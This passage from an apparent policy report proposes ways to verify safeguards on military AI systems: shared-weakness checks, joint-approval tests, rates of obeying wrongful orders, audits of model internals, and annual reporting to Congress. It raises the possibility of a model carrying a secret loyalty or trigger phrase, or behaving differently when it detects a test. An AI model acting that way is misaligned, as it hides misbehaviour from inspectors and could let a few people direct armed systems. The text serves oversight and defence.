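| No shared weakness | Which models, suppliers and update systems each group uses | Flaws common to different models |
| Joint approval | Whether anything moves in an exercise when one official withholds consent | Collusion or pressure |
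| Legal refusal | How often the software accepts wrongful orders and rejects lawful ones | A secret loyalty or trigger phrase |

Joint approval and limits on controllers are probably the easiest to verify, because inspectors can try to break the rule and see whether the system lets them. They should test the equipment as crews actually use it because, if Blair was right about the Minuteman codes, a lock can officially be in place for years while everyone who works with it knows the combination.

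Inspectors can fairly easily measure how often a model mistakenly obeys wrongful orders, since a test order is only a message. If it refused about 300 in a row, they could be 95 per cent confident that it would obey fewer than 1 per cent of similar orders. But a model might behave differently when it detected a test, or obey anyone who entered a secret phrase, which random tests would almost certainly miss. Forethought therefore wants independent auditors to examine the model's internal workings and training data, and ideally its training code. Research on detecting hidden loyalties is still developing, so a clean audit would be reassuring but not conclusive.

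Congress could require these checks before deployment and after major updates, as part of periodic reviews like those the Nuclear Threat Initiative recommends for nuclear systems. It could also ask the Pentagon to report each year the smallest number of people whose keys could together direct a third of the country's armed autonomous systems. If that number fell from 60 to 3, members could see the danger without understanding the software.
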